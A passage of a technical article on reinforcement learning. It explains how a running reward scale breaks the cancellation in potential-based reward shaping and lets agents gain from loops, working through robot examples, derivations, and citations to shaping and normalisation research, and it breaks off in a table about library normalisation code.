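# Running reward scaling and potential-based shaping: why a drifting scale stops the potentials from cancelling

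## Shaping rewards and why rewards are divided by a running scale

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a number, the reward $r_t$. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Practitioners often alter the reward before the agent learns from it. Reward shaping adds extra reward as a hint about how to do the task. Reward scaling divides the reward by a number to keep it at a convenient size, and it can be used together with shaping.

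Later reward counts for less than immediate reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and the return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of rewards from there to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-1-t} r_{T-1}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and $s_T$ is the state in which it ends.

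Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 10 for each parcel it delivers and 0 on every other step. Its state includes its position, whether it is carrying a parcel, and its battery charge, measured from 0 to 10. The charge is internal to the robot, but it is part of the state because it affects what happens next.

Many agents also train a critic, a function $V$ that estimates the return from a state. The critic learns from its temporal-difference (TD) error:

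$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the critic's estimate is 20 for the robot's present state and 22 for the next. On a step without a delivery, the error is 0 + 19.8 − 20 = −0.2, so the critic should slightly lower its estimate for the present state. On a step with a delivery, the error is 10 + 19.8 − 20 = 9.8. The error includes the full reward, so the reward's scale matters a lot to training.

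### A hint that the agent can farm

The robot's task reward is sparse. An untrained robot may wander for a long time before it delivers anything, and one with a flat battery never will, so a designer might add a bonus each time the charge rises. But the robot can then stay near the dock and collect the bonus repeatedly by running the battery down a little and recharging, for as long as the episode lasts.

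Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, encountered this problem with an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

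Klassen illustrates the failure with a numerical example. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100, with no discounting. Adding a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction makes a step forward worth 2, while a step back is still worth −1. The pair therefore gives a net reward of 1, and the bicycle can repeat it without limit. Raising the reward at the goal does not help, because enough repetitions will exceed any finite reward.

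### The telescoping sum

The repair is to take back on the way out whatever the agent received on the way in. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to each reward the shaping term

$$F_t = \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

In Klassen's example, the potentials along the road are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward adds 3 and a step back subtracts 3, so the total reward for the round trip is still −2, as it was without shaping. If the warehouse robot's potential equals its battery charge, the potential changes from step to step, but the rule that defines it stays fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) classes a fixed rule with a changing input as static shaping.

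Adding up the discounted shaping terms over an episode gives

$$F_0 + \gamma F_1 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}F_{T-1} = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$$

Every state between the first and the last appears twice. The potential of $s_1$ enters as $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ when the robot arrives and as $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ when it leaves. The two terms cancel because they have the same weight. This cancellation is called telescoping, and it leaves only the terms for the first and last states.

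In a four-step episode with $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot starts with a charge of 6, drives, recharges, drives again and finishes. The potential of the final state is 0, for a reason explained next.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Shaping term | Discounted shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 4.1 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | −2.7 | −2.187 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | −7 | −5.103 |

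The last column sums to −6, which is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The sum would still be −6 if the robot had recharged five times or not at all.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The agent's actions can't change the starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$, but they do affect the final term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, because they help decide where and when the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped reward is $1000\gamma$ for moving to the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for moving to the second. For any $\gamma$ above 10/99, the shaped agent therefore ends up at the first, even though its original reward is 0.

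Grześ's remedy is to set $\Phi(s_T) = 0$. Setting the last shaping term to zero instead would leave the sum ending in $\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})$, which depends just as much on the agent's actions. The rule also covers episodes that stop at a time limit, since the state in which such an episode stops is terminal for that episode. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it. For the robot, the final step subtracts whatever charge is left, here 7 units, from the reward, so finishing with a full battery brings no advantage.

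A task that never ends has no last state whose potential can be fixed, but Bahrpeyma notes that the end term still goes to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding shaping terms of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Klassen sets out the argument in terms of $Q^*(s,a)$, the best expected return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This function satisfies the Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the next action:

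$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with $Q^* - \Phi$ as its solution. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. When the robot's charge is 6, the values of driving, waiting and docking all fall by 6, so the best action stays the best. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

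Ng and colleagues also proved the theorem's converse, that any other added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best unless one assumes something further about the environment. A bonus that is not a difference of potentials may still do no harm in a particular warehouse, but it has no guarantee that holds in every environment. Ng and colleagues did allow one other change, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

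What happens in a closed loop follows from the sum. With no discounting, the shaping terms around a loop add up to exactly zero. With discounting, a loop of $n$ steps that starts and ends in state $s$ yields $(\gamma^n - 1)\Phi(s)$, which need not be zero. If the robot goes from charge 6 to 9 and back in two steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$, it loses 1.14. If the designer had instead set the potential to minus the missing charge, so that a charge of 6 had potential −4, a loop from there would gain 0.76. That looks like a farm, but it isn't one. Let $V(s)$ now stand for the true return from $s$ without shaping, and suppose the loop brings no task reward. An agent that goes round once and then carries on receives, in total,

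$$(\gamma^n - 1)\Phi(s) + \gamma^n\big(V(s) - \Phi(s)\big) = \gamma^n V(s) - \Phi(s)$$

An agent that skips the loop receives $V(s) - \Phi(s)$. This differs from the return for going round the loop by $(1 - \gamma^n)V(s)$, because the potential cancels. Going round therefore changes the agent's return only by the effect of the delay, which would be the same without shaping. Bahrpeyma likewise notes that individual steps around a loop may carry positive shaping reward, but no loop is profitable relative to the original objective.

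### Why rewards get a divisor

Training depends on how large the rewards are, although none of the above does. A neural network learns in small steps, and the length of each depends on the size of the error and on a step size that the practitioner chooses. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out that it is hard to choose a step size without knowing how large the errors will be. They also show that in the lower layers of a network, the update is a product of the error and the weights above, which both grow with the numbers that the network has to predict, so doubling those numbers quadruples the update. The critic's loss is usually the square of the TD error, so multiplying the rewards and the critic by $c$ multiplies the loss by $c^2$, as *POISE* (2026) notes.

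Reward sizes vary this much in practice. In the Atari game Pong the rewards are −1 and +1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1600. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) measured critic losses that differed by as much as ten orders of magnitude between Atari games and could also rise or fall substantially during training on one game. DQN, an early Atari-playing agent, handled the variation in rewards by clipping each one to the range from −1 to +1. Van Hasselt and colleagues object that clipping changes the task, because the agent then maximises how often it is rewarded rather than how much. Clipping would also break the telescoping sum, since the robot's final shaping term of −7 would become −1.

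Dividing rewards by a common scale preserves their proportions and saves some tuning. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) describes an agent that manages a power grid under wildfire risk, where the penalties for line failures are orders of magnitude larger than the rewards in an ordinary step. Standardising each episode's rewards, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, allowed the same learning rate to work for both a 54-bus and a 138-bus grid. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) also uses reward scaling to keep gradients stable across tasks with different reward magnitudes.

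The right divisor is rarely known before training, so the code estimates it along the way. A common estimate is a running standard deviation. For a stream of numbers $x_t$, which may be the rewards or something computed from them, the code keeps a running mean $\mu_t$ and a running mean of squares $\nu_t$:

$$\mu_t = (1-\beta_t)\mu_{t-1} + \beta_t x_t, \qquad \nu_t = (1-\beta_t)\nu_{t-1} + \beta_t x_t^2, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{\nu_t - \mu_t^2}$$

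Van Hasselt and colleagues wrote these updates for the critic's targets, but the updates work for any stream of numbers. Setting $\beta_t = 1/t$ gives every number seen so far equal weight, while a constant $\beta$ gives recent numbers more weight, which suits data whose scale keeps changing.

Suppose the robot's first 100 rewards alternate between +1 and −1, so $\sigma_t$ is 1, and the next reward is 10. With $\beta_t = 1/t$, the running scale jumps to about 1.40. If the reward of 10 came after 10,000 alternating rewards instead, the scale would rise by only half a per cent. With a constant $\beta$ of 0.01, the scale jumps to about 1.41 however long training has lasted.

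### One constant divisor does no harm

Suppose first that the scale does not move, and that the code divides every shaped reward by the same positive number $\sigma$:

$$\frac{r_t + F_t}{\sigma} = \frac{r_t}{\sigma} + \gamma\,\frac{\Phi(s_{t+1})}{\sigma} - \frac{\Phi(s_t)}{\sigma}$$

The last two terms are the shaping term of another potential, $\Phi/\sigma$. This potential is also fixed and is still zero at the end of the episode, so the theorem applies to it. Dividing the task reward by $\sigma$ only changes its units. If $\sigma$ is 2, the shaping terms in the robot's four-step episode sum to −3 instead of −6, and the robot still cannot change that sum by recharging. Dividing the task reward and the shaping term by different constants would not change the optimal policy either.

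This guarantee covers only which policy is optimal, not how training proceeds. *POISE* gives the same caution about its own scaling result, which applies only to the loss. Some algorithms also need a second adjustment. For example, soft actor-critic adds a bonus for varied actions to the reward, so if the rewards are divided by $\sigma$, the bonus's weight must be too, to preserve the balance between them.

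A running standard deviation, however, changes over time. Bahrpeyma suggests that practitioners who normalise rewards online might monitor the task reward and the shaping term separately, or even normalise them separately, and calls this "an implementation choice rather than a condition for policy invariance". That is right when the divisors are constant. But in the four-step episode, the charge of 4 is added when the robot arrives with it, divided by the scale at step 0, and subtracted when the robot leaves, divided by the scale at step 1. If the scale rises from 1 to 1.4 between those steps, the two terms don't cancel, which raises the questions of how much is left over and whether the robot can collect it repeatedly.

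## What remains when each step is divided by a different number

When the code divides the shaped reward at step $t$ by the running scale $\sigma_t$, the shaping term becomes $c_t F_t$, where $c_t = 1/\sigma_t$. Repeating the algebra of the telescoping sum with this extra factor gives the total of these scaled terms over an episode.

### The sum, line by line

Multiplying out the scaled shaping terms gives two sums:

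$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c_t F_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t+1}c_t\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c_t\Phi(s_t)$$

The first sum contains the potentials of the states in which the robot arrives, and the second contains the potentials of the states that it leaves. To line them up, renumber the first sum so that $t$ refers to the state of arrival:

$$= \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}c_{t-1}\Phi(s_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c_t\Phi(s_t)$$

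The robot never leaves the last state and never arrives in the first, so each sum has one term without a partner. Take those two terms out:

$$= \gamma^T c_{T-1}\Phi(s_T) - c_0\Phi(s_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t c_{t-1}\Phi(s_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t c_t\Phi(s_t)$$

In the unscaled version, which Grześ writes out in the same way, the two remaining sums are identical and disappear. Here they differ, because the arrival in $s_t$ carries the factor of step $t-1$ and the departure carries the factor of step $t$. Combining them gives

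$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c_t F_t = \gamma^T c_{T-1}\Phi(s_T) - c_0\Phi(s_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t (c_{t-1}-c_t)\Phi(s_t)$$

Mathematicians know this rearrangement as summation by parts.

The end term vanishes if the final potential is zero, as before. The start term is the same for every policy as long as the robot can't influence $c_0$. With the running standard deviation defined above, $\sigma_0$ already includes the first reward, so the first action can change this term slightly. The last sum is the residual shaping reward, which has one term for each intermediate state, equal to the potential of that state times the change in $c$ while the robot was there. If the scale never changes, every bracket is zero, leaving the ordinary telescoping sum divided by that constant scale.

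The four-step episode from the previous section had potentials 6, 4, 9, 7 and 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose the scale rises from 1 to 1.4 between steps 0 and 1 and then stays there. The only non-zero bracket belongs to the state with charge 4, and the residual is 0.9 × (1 − 1/1.4) × 4, or about 1.03. The scaled shaping terms therefore add up to −4.97 instead of −6. If the same rise comes one step later, when the robot's charge is 9, the residual is about 2.08 and the total is −3.92. The total now depends on how much charge the robot holds when the scale changes, which the robot can partly control.

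### Why linearity does not help

Division by a number is linear, so the code's output $c_t(r_t + F_t)$ equals $c_t r_t + c_t F_t$, and the shaping part splits again into an arrival term and a departure term. Linearity within a step doesn't preserve the cancellation, because the arrival term of one step has to cancel the departure term of the next, and the two steps have different factors.

Could the scaled terms be the shaping terms of some other potential? The natural candidate is $c_t\Phi(s)$, a potential that changes with time. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the invariance theorem to such potentials, which is the basis of a repair discussed later. Their shaping term uses the present potential for the state that the agent leaves and the next step's potential for the state in which it arrives. For the candidate potential, the term would have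 to be

$$\gamma c_{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - c_t\Phi(s_t)$$

The code produces $\gamma c_t\Phi(s_{t+1}) - c_t\Phi(s_t)$ instead. It divides a state's potential by the old scale on arrival and by the new scale on departure. Bahrpeyma describes a closely related error in systems that store and reuse experience. If the code recomputes the arrival potential with a later version of $\Phi$ but keeps the old departure potential, the sum over the trajectory no longer telescopes.

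The identity also applies when the task reward and the shaping term are normalised separately, as Bahrpeyma suggests. Large task rewards then can't move the shaping term's running scale, but if that scale drifts for other reasons, the potentials still don't cancel, and they leave the same residual with the new $c_t$ in it.

### The battery loop

Suppose the warehouse robot charges from 0 to 10 in one step and runs down from 10 to 0 in the next, with no discounting and no task reward. Without scaling, the shaping terms are +10 and −10, which cancel. If the scale is 1 at the first step and 1.25 at the second, the robot receives 10/1 = 10 and then loses 10/1.25 = 8, so it gains 2 by returning to its starting charge. The identity gives the same result, (1 − 0.8) × 10 = 2.

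The effect resembles repaying a loan after inflation. The robot receives 10 in shaping reward and later gives back 10, but if the scale has risen from 1 to 1.25 in between, the 10 it gives back counts as only 8, and it gains 2 from the loop. If the scale instead falls from 1 to 0.8, the 10 it gives back counts as 12.5, and the robot loses 2.5.

A robot that starts with a full battery goes round the same loop in the other order, so it receives the shaping penalty first and the bonus afterwards. This reverses the sign of what remains after scaling.

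| Battery at the start | Scale at the two steps | First step | Second step | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1, then 1.25 | +10 | −8 | +2 |
| Empty | 1, then 0.8 | +10 | −12.5 | −2.5 |
| Full | 1, then 1.25 | −10 | +8 | −2 |
| Full | 1, then 0.8 | −10 | +12.5 | +2.5 |

A general formula for loops explains the pattern. Suppose a loop begins at step $a$ in state $s$ and is back in $s$ at step $b$, without discounting. Applying the identity to these steps alone leaves the end terms $(c_{b-1} - c_a)\Phi(s)$. The changes $c_{t-1} - c_t$ inside the loop add up to $c_a - c_{b-1}$, so the end terms fold into the sum:

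$$\sum_{t=a}^{b-1} c_t F_t = \sum_{t=a+1}^{b-1}(c_{t-1}-c_t)\,\big(\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s)\big)$$

The robot gains when the scale rises while its potential is above its level at the start of the loop, or when the scale falls while its potential is below that level. It loses in the other two cases. Unlike the bicycle's bonus, the shaping term penalises departures, but when the scale is rising the penalty is too small to cancel the reward for arriving.

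Rescaling the results afterwards doesn't remove the gain. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that a positive factor shared by all the rewards in a training epoch has no effect on policy gradients computed from standardised returns. The factor multiplies every return, their mean and their standard deviation, so it cancels. A factor that changes between steps doesn't cancel. For example, two episodes might have equal task rewards, both before and after scaling, but only the first includes the battery loop, under a scale rising from 1 to 1.25. Their returns then differ by 2, and standardising them gives +1 and −1, as if the first episode had gone better at the task.

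### How large the residual can get

The sum of the absolute changes in a sequence from one step to the next is its total variation. For the factors $c_t$, it gives a simple bound on the residual:

$$\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t(c_{t-1}-c_t)\Phi(s_t)\right| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,|c_{t-1}-c_t|\,|\Phi(s_t)| \le \max_s|\Phi(s)|\,\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}|c_t-c_{t-1}|$$

The first step holds because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of its terms' absolute values. The second replaces every potential with the largest one and every $\gamma^t$ with 1. In the battery loop with the rising scale, the largest potential is 10 and the total variation is 0.2, so the bound is 2. The robot that starts empty collects exactly 2, so no smaller general bound of this form is possible.

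If the scale only rises or only falls, its total variation is $|c_0 - c_{T-1}|$. A scale that both rises and falls can have a much larger total variation and still end close to where it began, so comparing the scale at the start and end of an episode can miss most of the drift.

The bound is in scaled units, and a larger scale shrinks the task reward too. When the scale rises from 10 to 12.5, $c$ changes by only 0.02 and the loop yields 0.2, but a parcel delivered at scale 10 is worth only 1. In both cases the loop yields a fifth of what a parcel delivered at the loop's first step would earn. The size of the residual relative to the task reward therefore depends on the relative change in the scale and on the size of the potential compared with the task rewards.

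Suppose the designer adds 100 to the potential of every state except the final one. The constant cancels in the loop formula, so the battery loop still yields 2. It doesn't cancel at the end of the episode, because the final potential has to stay at zero. Bahrpeyma points out that, in episodic tasks generally, shifting only the non-terminal potentials changes the shaping function. With a fixed scale of 1 and no discounting, the added constant lowers the robot's return by 100 in every episode, however it behaves. With a drifting scale, the reduction is $100\,c_{T-1}$, which is 100 if the episode ends at scale 1 and 80 if it ends at scale 1.25. The robot therefore gains 20, the reward for two parcels at scale 1, by delaying the end until the scale has risen. A potential that is needlessly large everywhere makes the drift more harmful, even if the differences between states are modest.

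### Can the robot farm the loop without end?

Repeating a profitable loop may still yield only a limited total. If the scale only rises, the factors $c_t$ only fall, and they can't fall below zero, so their total variation is at most $c_0$, however long the episode lasts. Suppose the scale starts at 1 and grows by 25 per cent at every step while the robot charges and drains for ever. The first loop yields 2, the next 1.28, and each later loop 64 per cent of the one before, because the rewards shrink as the scale grows. All the loops together yield about 5.6, less than the reward for delivering one parcel at the start. If the scale only falls, the gains can grow from loop to loop, but a floor of $\sigma_{\min}$ under the divisor keeps the total variation below $1/\sigma_{\min}$.

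Without discounting, the robot can collect shaping reward indefinitely only if the scale keeps rising and falling in step with its loop. Suppose the scale alternates between 1 and 1.25, and the robot charges at 1 and drains at 1.25. Charging then adds 10 and draining subtracts 8, so every loop yields 2, however many times the robot repeats it. The robot gains by looping, as the bicycle did by riding in circles. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes and delayed endings. The alternating scale turns a shaping term that should cancel into such a bonus.

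Discounting makes the total finite but not necessarily small. If $c$ never changes by more than $d$ from one step to the next, the residual is at most $\max|\Phi|\,d\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. For the robot, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 0.2$, this bound is 198. The alternating loop collects about 99.5, or nearly ten parcels' worth at scale 1, because only every other change in the scale adds to the robot's return.

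The robot's own rewards help determine the scale, so a loop can cause the very oscillation that gives it a net gain. Suppose the robot charges one unit a step for ten steps and then spends all ten units in a single step, so that its rewards are +1 ten times and −10 once. Suppose also that the code keeps a running standard deviation with constant $\beta = 0.01$ and updates it before each division. The large negative reward then raises the scale just before the code divides by it, while the small positive rewards arrive as the scale is falling back. Once this pattern has settled, the scale moves only between about 3.09 and 3.23, but each loop yields a net gain of about 0.08. A parcel is worth about 3.1 at these scales, so about 40 loops, or 440 steps, bring in as much as one delivery. If the robot instead charges in one step and drains slowly, each loop yields a net loss of the same size.

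With $\beta_t = 1/t$, such a loop has less effect as training goes on. If rewards are bounded and the scale is bounded away from zero, the change per step shrinks roughly as $1/t$, so the total variation grows at most logarithmically with the number of steps. The total variation can in principle grow without limit, but an episode late in training adds very little to it.

Whether an agent can keep collecting shaping reward from the loop indefinitely therefore depends on the estimator and the discount, as well as on whether the scale drifts. How far real running scales move within an episode has to be measured.

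### A moving scale is a changed discount

Drift also has an interpretation in terms of discounting. Take any rewards $r_t$, shaped or not, and treat the path of the scale as given. The learner maximises the discounted sum of the scaled rewards from step $t$ onwards. Multiplying that sum by the positive number $\sigma_t$ doesn't change which continuation is best, and it gives

$$H_t = r_t + \gamma\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_{t+1}}\,r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_{t+2}}\,r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma'_t H_{t+1}, \qquad \gamma'_t = \gamma\,\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_{t+1}}$$

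This is an ordinary return on the unscaled rewards, except that the discount at step $t$ is $\gamma'_t$ instead of $\gamma$. The agent therefore becomes more short-sighted when the scale rises and more patient when it falls. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the scale rises by 1 per cent at each step, the discount becomes about 0.980, and the usual measure of how far ahead an agent looks, $1/(1-\gamma)$, drops from 100 steps to about 50. With the same $\gamma$, if the scale falls by more than 1 per cent in a step, the discount at that step exceeds 1, and a later reward counts for more than an immediate one.

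Other work has studied variable discounts. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) replaces the single $\gamma$ with a discount $\gamma(s,a,s')$ that depends on the transition. If the discount is random, the values depend on it only through its average for each transition. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the discount vary over time and gives step $i$, as seen from step $t$, an accumulated weight $\Gamma_{t,i}$. For a running scale, that weight is $\gamma^{i-t}\sigma_t/\sigma_i$.

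However, a running scale fits the transition-based framework only if the state is enlarged to include the running statistics. The scale depends on the rewards seen so far, so the same transition can have one discount early in training and another later, and the next state's value also depends on the scale. Bahrpeyma considers potentials that depend on the learner's internal quantities and cautions that a guarantee for a process enlarged to include them does not imply that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original task. The same caution applies to a running scale, which is also an internal quantity of the learner.

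### Why shaping and learner must share one discount

The lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, updated in March 2025, prove the shaping theorem by working backwards from the end of the episode, and the proof makes plain where the discount matters. (They credit a version of the result to Porteus in 1975, well before Ng, Harada and Russell.) Suppose that shaping has lowered the value of the next state by $\Phi(s')$. The learner multiplies that value by its own discount, here $\gamma'$, while the shaping term contains $\gamma$. Together, the shaping term and the discounted next value are

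$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma'\big(V(s') - \Phi(s')\big) = \gamma' V(s') - \Phi(s) + (\gamma - \gamma')\Phi(s')$$

If the discounts are equal, the last term is zero and every action in $s$ loses the same $\Phi(s)$. If they differ, an action gains or loses an amount that depends on the state it leads to. The $\gamma$ in the shaping term must therefore be the discount the learner applies.

A moving scale breaks this rule even when the programmer uses the same $\gamma$ in both places. Substituting $\gamma' = \gamma\sigma_t/\sigma_{t+1}$ turns the leftover into $\sigma_t\gamma(c_t - c_{t+1})\Phi(s_{t+1})$. This is the term for $s_{t+1}$ in the residual, apart from the discounting back to the start of the episode and the factor $\sigma_t$, which converts it to unscaled units. The mismatch in the discount and the failure to cancel are the same error. Even without a running scale, a designer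 who writes 1 in the shaping code and 0.99 in the learner creates the same mismatch as a scale that rises by about 1 per cent a step.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give a minimal example. An agent in state $s_0$ can go directly to $s_2$ or visit $s_1$ on the way. The potential is $x$ at $s_1$ and 0 elsewhere, so shaping with $\gamma_1$ adds $\gamma_1 x$ on entering $s_1$ and subtracts $x$ on leaving it. An agent that discounts with $\gamma_1$ values the detour exactly as before. An agent that discounts with $\gamma_2$ values it differently by $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)x$, and a suitable $x$ reverses its choice. The same arithmetic applies to the battery loop, where $\gamma_1 = 1$, $\gamma_2 = 0.8$ and $x = 10$, so the change is again 2.

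Skalse and Abate study inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), showed that assuming the wrong discount can lead to a reward function with different optimal policies, but added that nearly equal discounts would presumably give similar policies. Their 2024 work measures the distance between two reward functions from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for the opposite ranking. They prove that no wrong discount, however close to the right one, guarantees an error below 0.5, provided that the agent's actions have some effect and its behaviour is unaffected by shaping with its own discount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also shows that two reward functions that differ only by shaping with $\gamma_1$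 can be at distance 1 under $\gamma_2$.

The theorems describe worst cases over all reward functions, and they rely on making $x$ as large as necessary. A designer who has already chosen a potential does not face an arbitrarily large $x$. With $\Phi$ fixed, the leftover $(\gamma-\gamma')\Phi(s')$ goes to zero as the two discounts approach each other, and the total-variation bound limits the sum. The theorems do rule out a general tolerance, such as a drift of 0.1 per cent that would be safe for every potential.

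Agents that train a critic need consistent rewards as well as matching discounts. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that policy invariance carries over to these agents as long as the critic's training and its targets consistently use the shaped reward. Its code therefore adds the shaping term before the training library collects the reward, so that the term isn't included in some calculations and missing from others. If a running scale then divides the collected rewards, the divisor must be consistent too. Otherwise, estimates that the critic learned at one scale will be combined with rewards at another.

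### The task reward changes weight too

Even without a shaping potential, the learner maximises $\sum_t \gamma^t c_t r_t$ instead of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, so the weight it gives each delivery depends on the scale at the time.

Suppose the robot can deliver a parcel now or one step later, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the choice affects no other reward. In the original task the options are worth 10 and 9, so it should deliver now. If the scale rises from 1 to 1.25 between the two steps, they are worth 10 and 7.2, and delivering now is still better, by a larger margin. If the scale falls from 1 to 0.8, the effective discount is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the options are worth 10 and 11.25 and the robot does better to wait. The scale changes penalties in the same way, so when it rises, the robot has more reason to postpone them.

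With a final potential of zero, the full scaled return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c_t(r_t+F_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c_t r_t \;-\; c_0\Phi(s_0) \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t(c_{t-1}-c_t)\Phi(s_t)$$

The first sum is the reweighted task, and the last is the residual from shaping. The two can favour different behaviour. With a rising scale, the reweighted task favours early deliveries, while the residual favours holding a high charge for as long as the scale keeps rising. A repair that makes the potentials cancel removes only the residual, so the agent still solves the reweighted task rather than the original one.

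## Tracing the running scale through reward-normalisation code

The running scale usually comes from a wrapper, a layer of code between the environment and the agent that changes rewards as they pass through. Many of these wrappers follow OpenAI Baselines, OpenAI's published code for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and other algorithms. PPO collects a stretch of experience, improves the policy a little, and discards the experience. According to *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* in the ICLR Blog Track, the details of the Baselines code spread as popular libraries, including Stable-Baselines3, built their own PPO to match the Baselines version closely.

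Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, set out the Baselines scaling procedure as a short algorithm. For each incoming reward $r_t$, the code does three things:

1. It updates a discounted sum of the rewards so far, $R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t$, starting from zero.
2. It adds $R_t$ to a running mean and variance.
3. It passes on $r_t/\sigma_t$, where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of all the values of $R$ so far, including the newest.

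If the designer adds shaping before the wrapper, $r_t + F_t$ replaces $r_t$ throughout. The libraries call $R_t$ "returns" or "discounted reward", but it adds up past rewards, unlike the return $G_t$, which adds up future ones. We call $R_t$ the accumulator.

The third step divides by the standard deviation but doesn't subtract the mean. According to the source code of lagom, another reinforcement-learning library, subtracting the mean would alter the shape of the reward and might degrade performance. Subtracting a constant $m$ from every reward lowers the return by $m(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1})$, which depends on how long the episode lasts. A robot that earned 1 on every step would then earn 0 and have no reason to keep the episode going. In a task that never ends, the subtraction would be harmless because it lowers every return by the same amount.

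### The first three rewards

Taken literally, the algorithm fails at the first step, because a single number has a standard deviation of zero. The code avoids this by giving the statistics starting values. In Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments and wrappers, an earlier version of the statistics class starts with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a count of 0.0001. When a new number $x$ arrives, the class updates its count $n$, mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ as follows:

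$$\delta = x - \mu, \qquad \mu' = \mu + \frac{\delta}{n+1}, \qquad v' = \frac{1}{n+1}\left(nv + \delta^2\,\frac{n}{n+1}\right), \qquad n' = n + 1$$

Apart from the starting values, this gives every number equal weight, like the running standard deviation with $\beta_t = 1/t$ in the first section. The count of 0.0001 gives the starting variance only a ten-thousandth of the weight of one real observation.

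Suppose every raw reward is 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. The accumulator is 1 after the first step, so $\delta = 1$, and the new variance is (0.0001 + 0.0001/1.0001)/1.0001, or about 0.0002. Dividing the reward by the square root of the variance, 0.0141, gives a scaled reward of about 71. The next two steps use the same calculation.

| Reward | Accumulator | Running variance | Running scale | Scaled reward | After a clip at ±10 |
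|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0141 | 70.7 | 10 |
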